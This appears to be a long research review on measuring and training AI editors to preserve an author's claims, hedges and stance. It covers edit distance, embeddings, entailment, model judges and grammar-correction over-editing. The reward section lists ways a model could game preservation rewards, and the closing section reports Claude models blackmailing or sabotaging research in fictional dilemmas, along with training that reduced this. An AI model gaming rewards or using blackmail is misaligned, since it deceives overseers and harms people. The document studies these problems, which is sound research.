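
### Counting changed words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It is a poor measure of preservation because a small edit can change the meaning more than a large one. Deleting one "not" from a 100-word text changes 1% of the words but can reverse the author's main claim, while rewording 90 of the words might keep every claim.

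A small edit to a number can also change the meaning of a text. *MindCopilot*, a 2026 paper on writing with language models, gives the example of changing 273 K to 298 K. The edit replaces only two characters, but it changes the temperature from the freezing point of water to room temperature.

Edit distance is still useful when a request limits how much should change. If a user asks for spelling corrections and a third of the words change, the model has almost certainly over-edited. Edit distance also helps researchers interpret other results. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool that rewords text without changing its meaning, used a model judge to check the meaning and edit distance to check that the wording had changed. Without the edit-distance check, a high pass rate might only mean that the tool had barely changed the text.

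### Embedding similarity

Most studies calculate embedding similarity as the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two texts had the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers.

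The score falls clearly when an edit changes the topic, but it can hardly move when an edit reverses a claim. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). The edits kept about 93% of the wording but changed what the law required. To compare measures that use different scales, Baral calculated

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated),

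where the three terms are a measure's average scores for a sentence paired with itself, with its edited version and with an unrelated sentence. A margin of 1 means that the measure scored the edited law like an unrelated sentence, and 0 means that it didn't react. One version of BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, gave scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.193. Its margin was therefore 0.018/0.807, or 0.022.

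| Measure | Margin |
|---|---|
| Entailment, checked in both directions | 0.670 |
| Model judge | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 0.079 |
| Seven embedding measures | 0.022 to 0.039 |

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a working system. The system was meant to flag rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it raised an alarm if similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The harmful changes scored from 0.83 to almost 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored from 0.87 to 0.99, so no other threshold would have worked well either.

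Part of the difficulty is that reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while a faithful rewording replaces most of the words. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, and the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings therefore carry some information about meaning, but the amount of rewording in ordinary edits can hide it.

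Embedding scores can also stay high when most of the content is gone. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted much of a text, had a model reconstruct it and asked four people which facts had survived. When only a tenth of the text remained after deletion, about 3% of the facts survived, but BERTScore stayed near 0.84.

### Two conclusions from one embedding model

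Two studies used the same small embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, but interpreted its results in opposite ways. Van Nuenen took average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between personal stories and their rewrites as a sign that the content had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues saw edited essays shift across a map of embeddings and concluded that the essays' meaning had changed.

The measurements are compatible, because one researcher could reasonably call the same result a high similarity and another a large shift. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. A similarity of 0.87 gives a distance of 0.51, and the 0.22 that van Nuenen reports for random pairs of texts gives 1.25. A typical rewrite is therefore about 41% as far from the original as an unrelated text would be.

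A rewrite can be highly similar to its original and still change its claims. The comparison with random pairs shows that a rewrite is closer to its original than to a story about something else, which would be true even if the rewrite reversed the narrator's conclusion. Van Nuenen's examples include rewrites that changed what the narrator said.

A shift doesn't show that the claims changed, because a change of style can also move a text. In van Nuenen's data, rewrites that changed the style more were slightly less similar to their originals (a correlation of −0.26). The map of the essays is also hard to interpret because it shows only the two dimensions along which the texts differ most, and these could reflect tone or length as much as argument. All the essays were about self-driving cars, so a difference that would look tiny if the map included an unrelated text could stretch across the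 whole map.

The usual version of MiniLM-L6-v2 also cuts off everything after the first 256 tokens unless the user changes the settings or splits the text. By default, then, reversing the conclusion at the end of a long essay would not change the essay's embedding.

The best evidence of changed meaning in both studies is the printed examples, where anyone can compare the claims in the original and the rewrite. Researchers could also list the claims in a random sample of the originals and check whether each one appears in the rewrite. They would then know how often claims disappear at a given similarity, such as 0.85, for that kind of text.

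### Stance classifiers and style markers

Stance classifiers like those of Tsirtsis and colleagues can detect an edit that weakens an opinion without reversing it. But they need labelled examples for and against each issue, and nobody has a collection of memos about closing a repairs phone line. They also don't measure the reasons for an opinion, so the score might not change if an edit replaced all the arguments in the memo with more common ones but still opposed the closure.

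Style markers, such as the number of contractions, can show a loss of voice even when every claim survives. However, each marker captures only one aspect of style, and two markers can seem to conflict. Van Nuenen's rewrites had a more varied vocabulary than the originals, which might suggest more individual writing. But GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the words in the rewrites more easily, which might suggest less individual writing. Neither measure would detect a change in meaning caused by a missing "not".

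### Entailment and question answering

An entailment check uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Researchers can test whether the original implies the edited version, which helps detect added claims, and whether the edited version implies the original, which helps detect lost ones.

| Draft | Edit | Draft implies edit? | Edit implies draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dye probably caused the rash. | The dye caused the rash. | No | Yes |
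| The fee is unfair and illegal. | The fee is unfair. | Yes | No |
| We should not renew the lease. | We should renew the lease. | No | No |
| We should not renew the lease. | We should let the lease end. | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can test whether the draft implies the edit, which reveals additions and strengthened claims, and whether the edit implies the draft, which reveals omissions and weakened claims. A shortened text can't imply everything in a longer one, so when the author has asked for cuts, researchers should check her claims one at a time.

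This approach was the most sensitive in Baral's test, but Frias got a much worse result. An entailment model scored a faithful rewrite above a harmful one 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% of the time on a separately written set, barely better than guessing. Baral's edits followed fixed patterns such as removing a negation, which resemble the data used to train entailment models. Baral also didn't test faithful paraphrases, so the result shows that the score drops when the law changes, but not that it stays high when only the wording changes.

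In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested whether automatic measures score a summary the same after harmless changes. They altered summaries of stories, court judgments and research papers in seven ways meant to keep them accurate, then rescored them with six measures, two of them built on entailment. Scores on all six shifted after some of the changes. Several measures were unreliable on equivalent negations, as when "the appeal failed" becomes "the appeal did not succeed".

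Question answering compares the draft and the edited text one question at a time. Someone writes questions that can be answered from the draft, such as "What does the author want to do about the phone line?", and checks whether the answers are the same in the edited text. Mujahid and colleagues describe two tools, QAGS and QuestEval, that generate and answer such questions automatically to check summaries.

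When preservation is measured by asking questions about the text, the result depends heavily on which questions are asked. "Did repeat visits rise?" may get a yes whether the text says they rose or probably rose, so a test for the hedge has to ask how sure the author is. Questions based only on the edited text can't reveal an omission. Even with questions based on the draft, the test will miss the loss of an unusual reason the author gave if nobody thinks to ask about it.

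### Model judges

Researchers can also give both texts to a model judge and ask whether the meaning is the same. A judge can consider claims, hedges and tone together, but its verdict may depend on how much else has changed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one harmful change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged each passage twice, first with only that change and then after Gemma, one of the four, had also reworded the surrounding text. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the change.

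| Judge | Planted change only | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The altered sentence was identical in all three conditions. In one case, DeepSeek, acting as the judge, noticed the change but still approved the reworded passage, describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". An assistant that improves a whole paragraph produces this kind of text, with one changed hedge among many harmless changes.

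The checklist required the judges to check qualifications, frequency, scope and similar details, and to reject a text if its certainty had changed. It worked well here, but it may also cause judges to reject good edits. With the checklist, GLM rejected eight of 77 control texts that differed from the original only in a heading. Kaliutau didn't test faithful rewordings of whole passages.

Scoring rules can also hide serious errors. Baral's model judge used a rubric that deducted one point out of ten for each legal error. A clause whose legal force had changed contained only one error, so it averaged 6.69. In a further comparison, replacing the detailed rubric with a simple instruction raised the judge's margin from 0.42 to 0.69.

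Hedges need a separate comparison. Belem and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders, because a judge may favor whichever text comes first. If the two verdicts disagreed, they counted the pair as a tie.

### A claim score weighted by the author

Claims are a better unit than words for measuring preservation, if the writer can say how much each claim matters. Suppose the woman who wrote the memo about the repairs phone line assigns weights to its claims before seeing an edit. She gives 5 to keeping the line open, 4 each to her points about rambling callers and shorter hours, 3 to the trial result, and 2 each to the £900 saving and the man who smelled gas, for a total of 20.

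One of the earlier 40-word versions keeps her conclusion, the saving, the trial result and the gas call. It says that people ramble but not why this is useful, and it leaves out the shorter hours, so it loses both claims weighted 4. Four of the six claims survive, a plain recall of 4/6, or 0.67. The weighted score is lower:

weighted recall = weight of surviving claims / weight of all claims = (5 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 20 = 0.60

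The version written with the ordered rule keeps the two claims weighted 4 instead of the saving and the trial result. Its plain recall is also 0.67, but its weighted recall is 15/20, or 0.75.

Raters should count a claim as surviving only if the edited text still presents it as the author's view, in support of the same side. The fluent version that seemed to support the web form mentions four of her topics (the saving, repeat visits, what phone calls reveal and shorter hours), with a combined weight of 13. If raters counted topics, it would score 0.65, higher than the version that keeps her conclusion. Under the stricter rule, only the saving and the rise in repeat visits survive.

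| 40-word version | Plain recall | Weighted recall | Hedges and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the saving and the trial result | 0.67 | 0.60 | Kept |
| Keeps the rambling callers and shorter hours | 0.67 | 0.75 | Kept |
| Seems to support the web form | 0.33 | 0.25 | Trial result made surer |

For each surviving claim, a rater also records whether it has become more or less certain and whether it covers more or fewer cases. This check needs its own score, because if it were combined with recall in a single number, an editor could make up for deleting "probably" by keeping another of the writer's claims.

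The word limit affects what counts as a good score. If the saving and the gas call are dropped from the shortened claims listed earlier, 38 words remain and weighted recall is 16/20, or 0.80. No other selection of those claims within 40 words scores higher, so 0.75 is close to the best possible result.

Even weighted recall can fail to reveal a serious loss. A text that kept everything except the author's conclusion would also score 0.75. Authors should be able to mark some claims as essential, and an edit that loses one should fail regardless of its score. Recall also doesn't measure what the editor adds, so raters need to list new claims as well.

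### Who can judge what the author meant

The author knows what she meant, but she may read that meaning into an ambiguous sentence or overlook a small change. Other people can misread what she meant. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels that 123 social media users gave their own posts with labels from other people and from models. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race did better than other readers, and models did better than both on most emotions.

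Agreement among readers doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Dealing with Controversy* (2024) asked people to write responses that expressed a particular way of coping with a conflict, such as attacking. Three readers then tried to identify the coping strategy in 100 of the texts. They were unanimous on 42, but only 28 of those judgments matched what the writer had been asked to express. Some writers may have failed to express the assigned strategy. Emotions and coping strategies are also probably harder to infer than what someone wants done, such as closing a phone line, though irony and polite hedging could obscure that too.

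Trained editors compare texts closely and know how much a small word can matter, but they can't tell which of two accurate claims the author would rather keep. Lay readers can show what an edit communicates to its audience. If most of the memo author's colleagues think she supports the web form after reading the edited version, the edit has failed even if she is happy with it.

Raters should also be asked whether an edit is faithful to the original, a question Miletić and Falk didn't include. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), people rated rewrites on how well they preserved information, among other qualities. The raters generally accepted new word order and synonyms but strongly penalized small shifts in fact or intent.

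A human revision baseline shows how much a person changed a draft and in which direction, without relying on anyone's opinion of the result. But the person may have changed her mind while revising or, like the students who wrote about self-driving cars, followed an expert's advice. Her revision is also only one of many she might have accepted, so a model can depart from the baseline without doing anything wrong, for example by correcting a comma she missed.

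### How well raters and measures agree

People often disagree even when they answer the same question about the same texts. The statistics below aren't strictly comparable, but in all of them 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How well simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning (analysed by Baral) | Five law students | 0.33 |
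| Which of two texts sounded more certain (Belem and colleagues) | 129 online participants | 0.25 |
| Single edits to arguments, on qualities such as similarity and fluency | Three native English speakers per edit | 0.33 |

The edits to arguments come from *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Raters in these studies disagree partly because they apply different standards. Three of the five law students gave the clauses an average of 7.61 out of 10 and the other two gave them 4.34, so a clause's score would depend heavily on who rated it.

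When human raters disagree with each other, researchers can conclude less from a measure that matches their ratings. The correlation between one law student's ratings and the average of the other four was 0.60, which is a rough standard for a useful rater. A model judge reached 0.76, while the best of the embedding and entailment measures reached 0.48. Measuring only how much shorter the simplified clause was gave 0.64, because the students deducted points for errors and the most common error was omission.

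That length measure had a margin of only 0.011 when Baral changed the law, the lowest of any measure tested. It predicted the students' ratings well but would be useless for catching a reversal. A measure of preservation therefore needs to both predict readers' ratings and catch reversals.

According to *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which introduced the insurance ratings, most existing measures also regularly gave simplifications higher scores than people did. A tool that relied on these measures would therefore approve too many bad edits. Good results on one kind of text may not carry over to another, since *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such measures, found that studies often reported inconsistent correlations with human judgment.

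### SpecEval and the rule on unrequested changes

Model judges can also test whether models follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, September 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each rule. When each company's own model judged that company's models on that company's rules, Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The companies' rules differ, so a higher score may partly reflect easier rules.

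The test covered 46 OpenAI rules, including one against making unrequested changes to a text. Ahmed and colleagues chart the models' scores on every rule but analyse only two in detail, on refusals and preventing imminent harm. The editing score would be imprecise anyway, because with only 20 prompts, a score of 80% would be consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The researchers also chose prompts that had produced a range of good and bad responses, so the scores don't estimate how often models break a rule in everyday use.

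Three people checked 60 responses, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that most responses followed the rules. Their statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two raters each approve 95% of responses and agree on 90% of them. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.95² + 0.05²), so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is about −0.05 despite the high raw agreement. A test of editing could avoid this problem by including more edits that break the rule.

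Model judges can also apply a rule too literally. In *SpecEval*, they marked responses as violations for giving detailed instructions on reviving an unconscious swimmer, because OpenAI's rule called for generic advice. A judge that applied the editing rule this literally might fail a model for changing "skips" to "skip" after the user asked it to make "the nurse" plural.

### A test that starts with the author

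A better test would record what writers want to keep before they see an edit that could influence them. Researchers could recruit 200 people for each type of request, such as correcting grammar or halving the length, and ask each to bring a draft they plan to send.

1. The author lists her claims, weights them from 1 to 5 and marks the essential ones. She notes how sure she is of each claim, whom it covers and whether she expects her readers to reject it. She also underlines any wording she wants to keep.
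2. She revises the draft herself. The researchers use this as the human revision baseline but don't ask her to rate it, because she would recognize it.
3. A model and a professional editor each edit the original draft without seeing her list. A second editor prepares another version and plants one error in it, such as a missing "probably".
4. She receives the three versions in random order and in the same layout, without learning who made them. She marks each claim as kept, changed or missing, and says whether it has become surer or broader. She then sees the changes highlighted beside her draft, corrects her answers and chooses which version she would send.
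5. Two other trained editors compare each version with her list. Lay readers see a single version and write down what they think the author wants and how sure she is.

The main result would be the share of edits that lose, reverse or misstate at least one essential claim. If professional editors made such errors in 10% of drafts and the model in 20%, and their failures were unrelated, a study with 200 authors would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would report weighted recall, hedges, scope, added claims and underlined wording separately.

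Researchers can use the planted errors to estimate how many mistakes authors miss. If authors caught 80 out of 100 planted errors and reported damage in 12% of the model's edits, the true rate would be about 15%, assuming the model's errors were as noticeable as the planted ones. Researchers could also run every automatic measure on the same edits to see which measures detected the damage authors cared about.

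Authors mark the claims they expect readers to reject, so the researchers could compare how often the model lost those claims with how often it lost others of equal weight in the same draft. If it lost the unwelcome claims more often than the professional editor did, that would be direct evidence that the model treats dissent differently.

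## Prompting and training models to preserve more

The simplest way to preserve more of a text is to ask the model to, but this works only in part. Van Nuenen's instruction to keep the author's voice reduced the changes in style by 32%, but when Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the models' summaries overgeneralized more. So researchers have also tried changing the training, the software around the model and the form of its output. They have made the most progress in grammar correction, where they have studied over-editing longest.

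### Why grammar benchmarks reward caution

Benchmarks for minimal edits mostly consist of essays by people learning English, with corrections by human annotators. Precision (P) is the share of a model's changes that match the annotators' corrections. Recall (R) is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model makes. The main score combines them but gives precision more weight:

F₀.₅ = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

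Suppose an essay has ten errors. One editor makes 20 changes and fixes eight of the errors, for a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. Another makes five changes and fixes four, for a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. A score that weighted precision and recall equally would give both editors 0.53, but F₀.₅, which favors precision, gives the first 0.44 and the second 0.67. The usual reason for favoring precision is that suggesting a wrong change is worse than missing an error (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025, *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*). An editor can't score well by returning every essay unchanged, because its recall would be zero.

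The score is only as reliable as the annotators' corrections. When Staruch and colleagues used a Llama model to restore normal spacing in the corrected sentences of three collections, it also changed some of the words. A manual check found that most of these changes fixed errors the annotators had missed, and the researchers estimate that at least 5% of the corrections were faulty. A model that fixes an error the annotators missed gets a lower precision score. A sentence also often has several valid corrections, so Zhan, Zhang and colleagues use an automated judge that checks whether each edit is grammatical, faithful and fluent. It agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

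F₀.₅ also counts every unnecessary change equally. Adding a needless comma costs a model as much as deleting "not".

### Fine-tuning and filtering

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Developers of older correction systems often removed sentences that needed no correction from the training examples, because those systems missed too many errors. Staruch and colleagues instead turned each corrected sentence into an extra example in which the right response was to change nothing. The model learned both to change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat" and to leave "Alice has a cat" unchanged.

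With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, training only on sentences with errors gave a precision of 60.7 and a recall of 58.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Including the collections' error-free sentences raised precision to 69.0, and the extra examples raised it to 71.4, while recall fell to 53.4. The researchers then trained on the error-free sentences last and varied how strongly the model learned from them. At the strongest setting, precision reached 79.7, but the model made only a quarter of the needed corrections. Developers can choose how cautious an editor is, but they must retune the setting for each model.

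Edit-wise preference optimization, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a model for individual edits instead of whole sentences, so a sentence with one good correction and one needless synonym doesn't have to be judged good or bad as a whole.

A third method lets a model over-edit and then repairs the result. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, told GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can". They then trained a smaller model on pairs of original and over-corrected sentences. Some of its training targets kept only the GPT-3.5 changes that matched the annotators' corrections and restored the original wording elsewhere. On the BEA-2019 test, a standard benchmark, precision rose from 51.9 after over-editing to 78.0 after repair, while recall fell only from 69.4 to 67.8. The method did less well on another benchmark, CoNLL-2014, scoring 65.1 against 67.8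 for the best comparable system.

### Voting on single edits

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a four-step method that reduces over-editing without training.

1. A model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness so that the outputs differ.
2. A program compares each output with the original and lists the edits.
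3. It counts how many of the eight outputs contain each edit.
4. It applies to the original only those edits whose count reaches a chosen threshold.

In one example, a learner wrote that students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling" when "the semester start". The table shows which of Llama 3.1 8B's edits remained at each of three thresholds. The ranges in the second column follow from the thresholds at which each edit disappeared.

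| Edit | Outputs with this edit | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → starts | 7 or 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| can not → can't | 4 to 6 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| beach → the beach | 4 to 6 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| travelling → traveling | 4 to 6 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| beach → beaches | 2 or 3 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |

At the highest threshold, the program fixes the one clear error and keeps the British spelling. The annotator had also changed "away from" to "over", an edit that no version in the example includes. Because "can't get over the sunshine" and "can't get away from the sunshine" mean different things, a careful editor would have asked the writer which she meant.

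Voting helped most on texts with few errors. On the English collection with the fewest errors, Llama's score rose from 22.9 to 36.9 as its precision nearly doubled, though its recall fell from 61.5 to 33.1. Voting brought little or no gain on most collections that needed many corrections, and on one set of German texts it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 56.5 to 52.8. The method also requires generating eight times as many outputs, though generating more than that improved scores little.

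Voting removes changes that a model makes only occasionally. If a model replaced "kindly do the needful" in all eight outputs, voting would keep the replacement. Voting is therefore likely better at stopping random over-editing than at stopping normalization, which is by nature consistent.

### Prompts that list the permitted edits

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, changed only what they sent to the model. Telling seven models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase improved the scores of six, though their recall fell by 6 to 22 points. They then added a list of 25 kinds of error, such as a wrong article, and told the models to correct nothing else. When the prompt already contained sample corrections, this list helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered the scores of the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4.

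They next refined the prompts with help from Claude. The version for Gemini replaced the 25 categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 on BEA-2019, compared with about 56.5 when simply asked to fix all the errors. The same prompt made the much smaller Qwen3-8B so cautious that it fixed only 7% of the errors in the development set. So a company that switches models can't assume that its old editing prompt will still work.

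Sending many sentences at once also reduced over-editing. Gemini left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together. The strongest models scored best with about 15 sentences at a time, and larger batches left more awkward wording unchanged. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model restyles each sentence less when its attention is spread over many, but they didn't test this. The sentences were also shuffled and unrelated, so the result doesn't show that a model will edit a whole letter more carefully than a single paragraph.

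The table compares results for the five methods on BEA-2019. The systems use different models, so it can't show which method is best.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on error-free sentences last | Gemma 2 27B | 82 | 67 | 78.7 |
| Refined prompt and batches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 66 | 78.3 |
| Edit-wise preference optimization | Mistral 7B | 78 | 68 | 75.9 |
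| Over-correcting, then restoring | GPT-3.5 and T5 | 78 | 68 | 75.7 |
| Voting on edits | Qwen3-8B | 74 | 54 | 68.7 |

Even with the two best systems, nearly one change in five didn't match the annotators' corrections. None of these experiments checked whether the edits preserved the writers' claims. Making fewer needless changes gives a model fewer chances to damage a claim, but a model with high precision could still damage an important one.

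### Keeping more opinions in a summary

A summary's main fault is often what it leaves out. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) had models count how many reviews or political tweets took each side before summarizing them, then measured the mismatch between the balance of opinions in the sources and in the summary. Counting worked best with an instruction to think step by step, which made little difference on its own. Together they reduced GPT-4o mini's mismatch on product reviews from 30.2 to 25.9, and Llama 3 70B's on tweets from 38.4 to 33.0. However, Llama 3 70B got slightly worse on reviews, and the smaller Llama 3 8B got clearly worse, from 25.5 to 30.0. In one example, the small model skipped the counting. Giving the models the true counts worked better than having them count, so miscounting probably explains some of the remaining mismatch.

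*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses training instead. A model first summarized a full set of documents. It then wrote a second summary with a tenth of the documents removed, all from the side the first summary covered most, and a third with a tenth removed from the side it covered least. A program picked the most and least balanced of the three summaries, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the more balanced one. The training gave more weight to pairs that helped correct for whichever side the model had recently covered too little.

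Across three small models, this method reduced the tendency to favour the same side in summary after summary by 62% to 73%, but the imbalance within a typical summary fell by only 12% to 21%. Someone who reads a single summary would therefore benefit less than a company that summarizes thousands of reviews. Human raters compared 30 pairs of summaries and found this method fairer than ordinary preference training in 18 and less fair in nine. A rival prompting method also improved balance but made the summaries worse in most comparisons of fluency, relevance and accuracy.

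Aghaebe and colleagues separate deciding what to say from writing it. For film reviews, one model extracts each critic's opinion of aspects such as the script and the pacing. A formula then finds the overall description that differs least from the critics' combined opinions, and a second model only puts that description into words. A model judge scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they showed disagreement. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.2 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.4 with this method. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1, so the method may hinder a model that can already handle disagreement.

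The formula may also leave out lone dissenters. If it adds up disagreements one aspect at a time, the description with the least disagreement is the majority view of each aspect. If seven critics praised a script and one hated it, the result would be praise.

A single author's dissent should keep its full strength, but separating the work into steps could still be useful. An assistant could list the claims in the memo about the repairs phone line, each with its hedge, and let the author choose among them before it writes the 40-word version.

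### Rewards for preservation and how to game them

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a general assistant specifically to keep a user's hedges and stance when it edits, though the closest projects reward related qualities.

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to propose separate edits that make an argument more appropriate. Classifiers check whether each edit looks like one a person would make, including whether it is fluent and stays close to the original. One part of the reward is the share of edits that pass. If four of five edits pass, the model gets 0.8, but a single trivial edit that passes would earn 1.0, so this part alone would teach the model to change almost nothing. To prevent this, the other part measures how appropriate the argument is after the passing edits are applied. However, a model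 could also score well by softening a harsh but legitimate objection.

*RLDE* (2026) rewards a document editor for improving a paragraph's scores on several measures of quality. The paper warns that a model could raise readability just by deleting text. It penalizes edits that achieve nothing, but does not penalize deliberately leaving a sentence alone, so the model at least has no reason to make needless changes.

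Rewards can also come from a model that has learned to judge edits. *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (Li and Wan, 2026) found that such a reward worked significantly better than fixed rules on that task. But learned judges can miss harmful edits. Kaliutau's judges approved more harmful changes when the surrounding text had also changed, and a model in training could learn to exploit that weakness.

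A penalty for unrequested changes is easy to analyse for grammar. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each needed correction and loses λ points for each change nobody wanted. If the probability that a change is needed is p, the expected reward for making it is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should make any change that is more likely than not to be needed. With λ = 4, it should wait until it is 80% sure. Copying the draft earns nothing, so a model that can identify even one error with enough confidence has a reason not to copy.

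Copying the draft unchanged becomes a serious problem when a user asks a model to improve or shorten a text, because these requests have no fixed list of needed corrections. The copy keeps every claim, every hedge and the author's voice, so it scores well on preservation. A developer could block this by giving no reward to a text that exceeds the word limit, but a model could still score well with a bad edit in other ways.

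| What the reward counts | How a model could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the draft | Copy the draft, or reverse a claim by changing one word | Check the request and each claim separately |
| Number of claims kept | Cut hedges to make room for more claims | Count a claim only if its hedge and scope survive |
| Few changed words | Leave errors in place | Reward needed corrections |
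| Readability | Delete the difficult parts | Subtract points for missing claims |
| Match with the author's style | Overuse her favourite phrases | Limit each feature to its usual rate in her writing |

Another weakness of style rewards is that a text can sound like the author but say something she doesn't believe. *PersRM-R1* (2025), a project on reward models for personal style, includes a prompt that asks for close synonyms of five or six words, "preferably adjectives, adverbs, or verbs". The prompt forbids changes to names and numbers and requires the meaning to stay the same. But English often expresses doubt through adverbs and verbs, and replacing "probably" with "surely" would make a claim more certain without changing any name or number.

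Users' corrections of an assistant's edits could supply better training data. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used people's corrections of machine translations this way. Someone who corrects a translation presumably prefers the new version, so nobody has to ask them. The best results came from first training the model to imitate the corrected translations and then training it on pairs of machine translations and their corrections. A user who puts back a "probably" that an assistant deleted creates a similar pair. But the method would count every loss the user failed to notice as approved.

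### Does preference training cause normalization?

Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and some evidence suggests that people choose polish and confidence. *Verbalized Sampling* found that raters tended to prefer familiar wording. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertively written answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that the ratings developers use for training are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

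Those ratings mostly concern answers to questions. A reader who asks when a train leaves may reasonably prefer the answer without "I think". In an edit, the doubt belongs to the author, and the rater often doesn't know why she expressed it. If raters see two edited versions and don't compare them closely with the draft, they may prefer the one that dropped her "probably" because it looks tidier, and the model would learn from that choice.

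Other evidence suggests that preference training is not the main cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that, by an outside measure, most of the gain in predictability came from the earlier stage in which models imitate example answers. Staruch and colleagues also attribute over-correction to what happens before preference training. They point to next-word prediction in pre-training and the freedom that models gain from learning to follow instructions, but they didn't test this explanation. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain more often than more certain, which doesn't fit a general preference for confidence.

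Preference training can reduce the problem. Edit-wise preference optimization uses it to limit over-correction so effectively that adding voting brought no gain on the texts with the fewest errors. Li and colleagues use it to make summaries more balanced. In both cases the preferred text was the more faithful one, so the effect depends on which text is marked as preferred. Training on general quality ratings probably adds some polish and may remove some hedges, but nobody has shown that it explains reversed conclusions or missing claims.

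To test this directly, researchers could train three copies of one model that differ only in their training on human ratings. The first would get no such training. The second would learn from raters who see only the edited texts, and the third from raters who check each edit against a list of the author's claims. All three would then edit the same drafts. If the second copy dropped more hedges than the first, that would be good evidence that ordinary ratings cause the loss. The third copy's edits would show whether better instructions to raters prevent it.

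### Training on principles

A developer could also teach a model why an author's claims matter instead of showing it thousands of faithful edits. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches to teaching ethical conduct, testing Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they could reach a goal by, for example, blackmailing someone or sabotaging research.

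Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma matched that result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the conversations looked much less like the test. That model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

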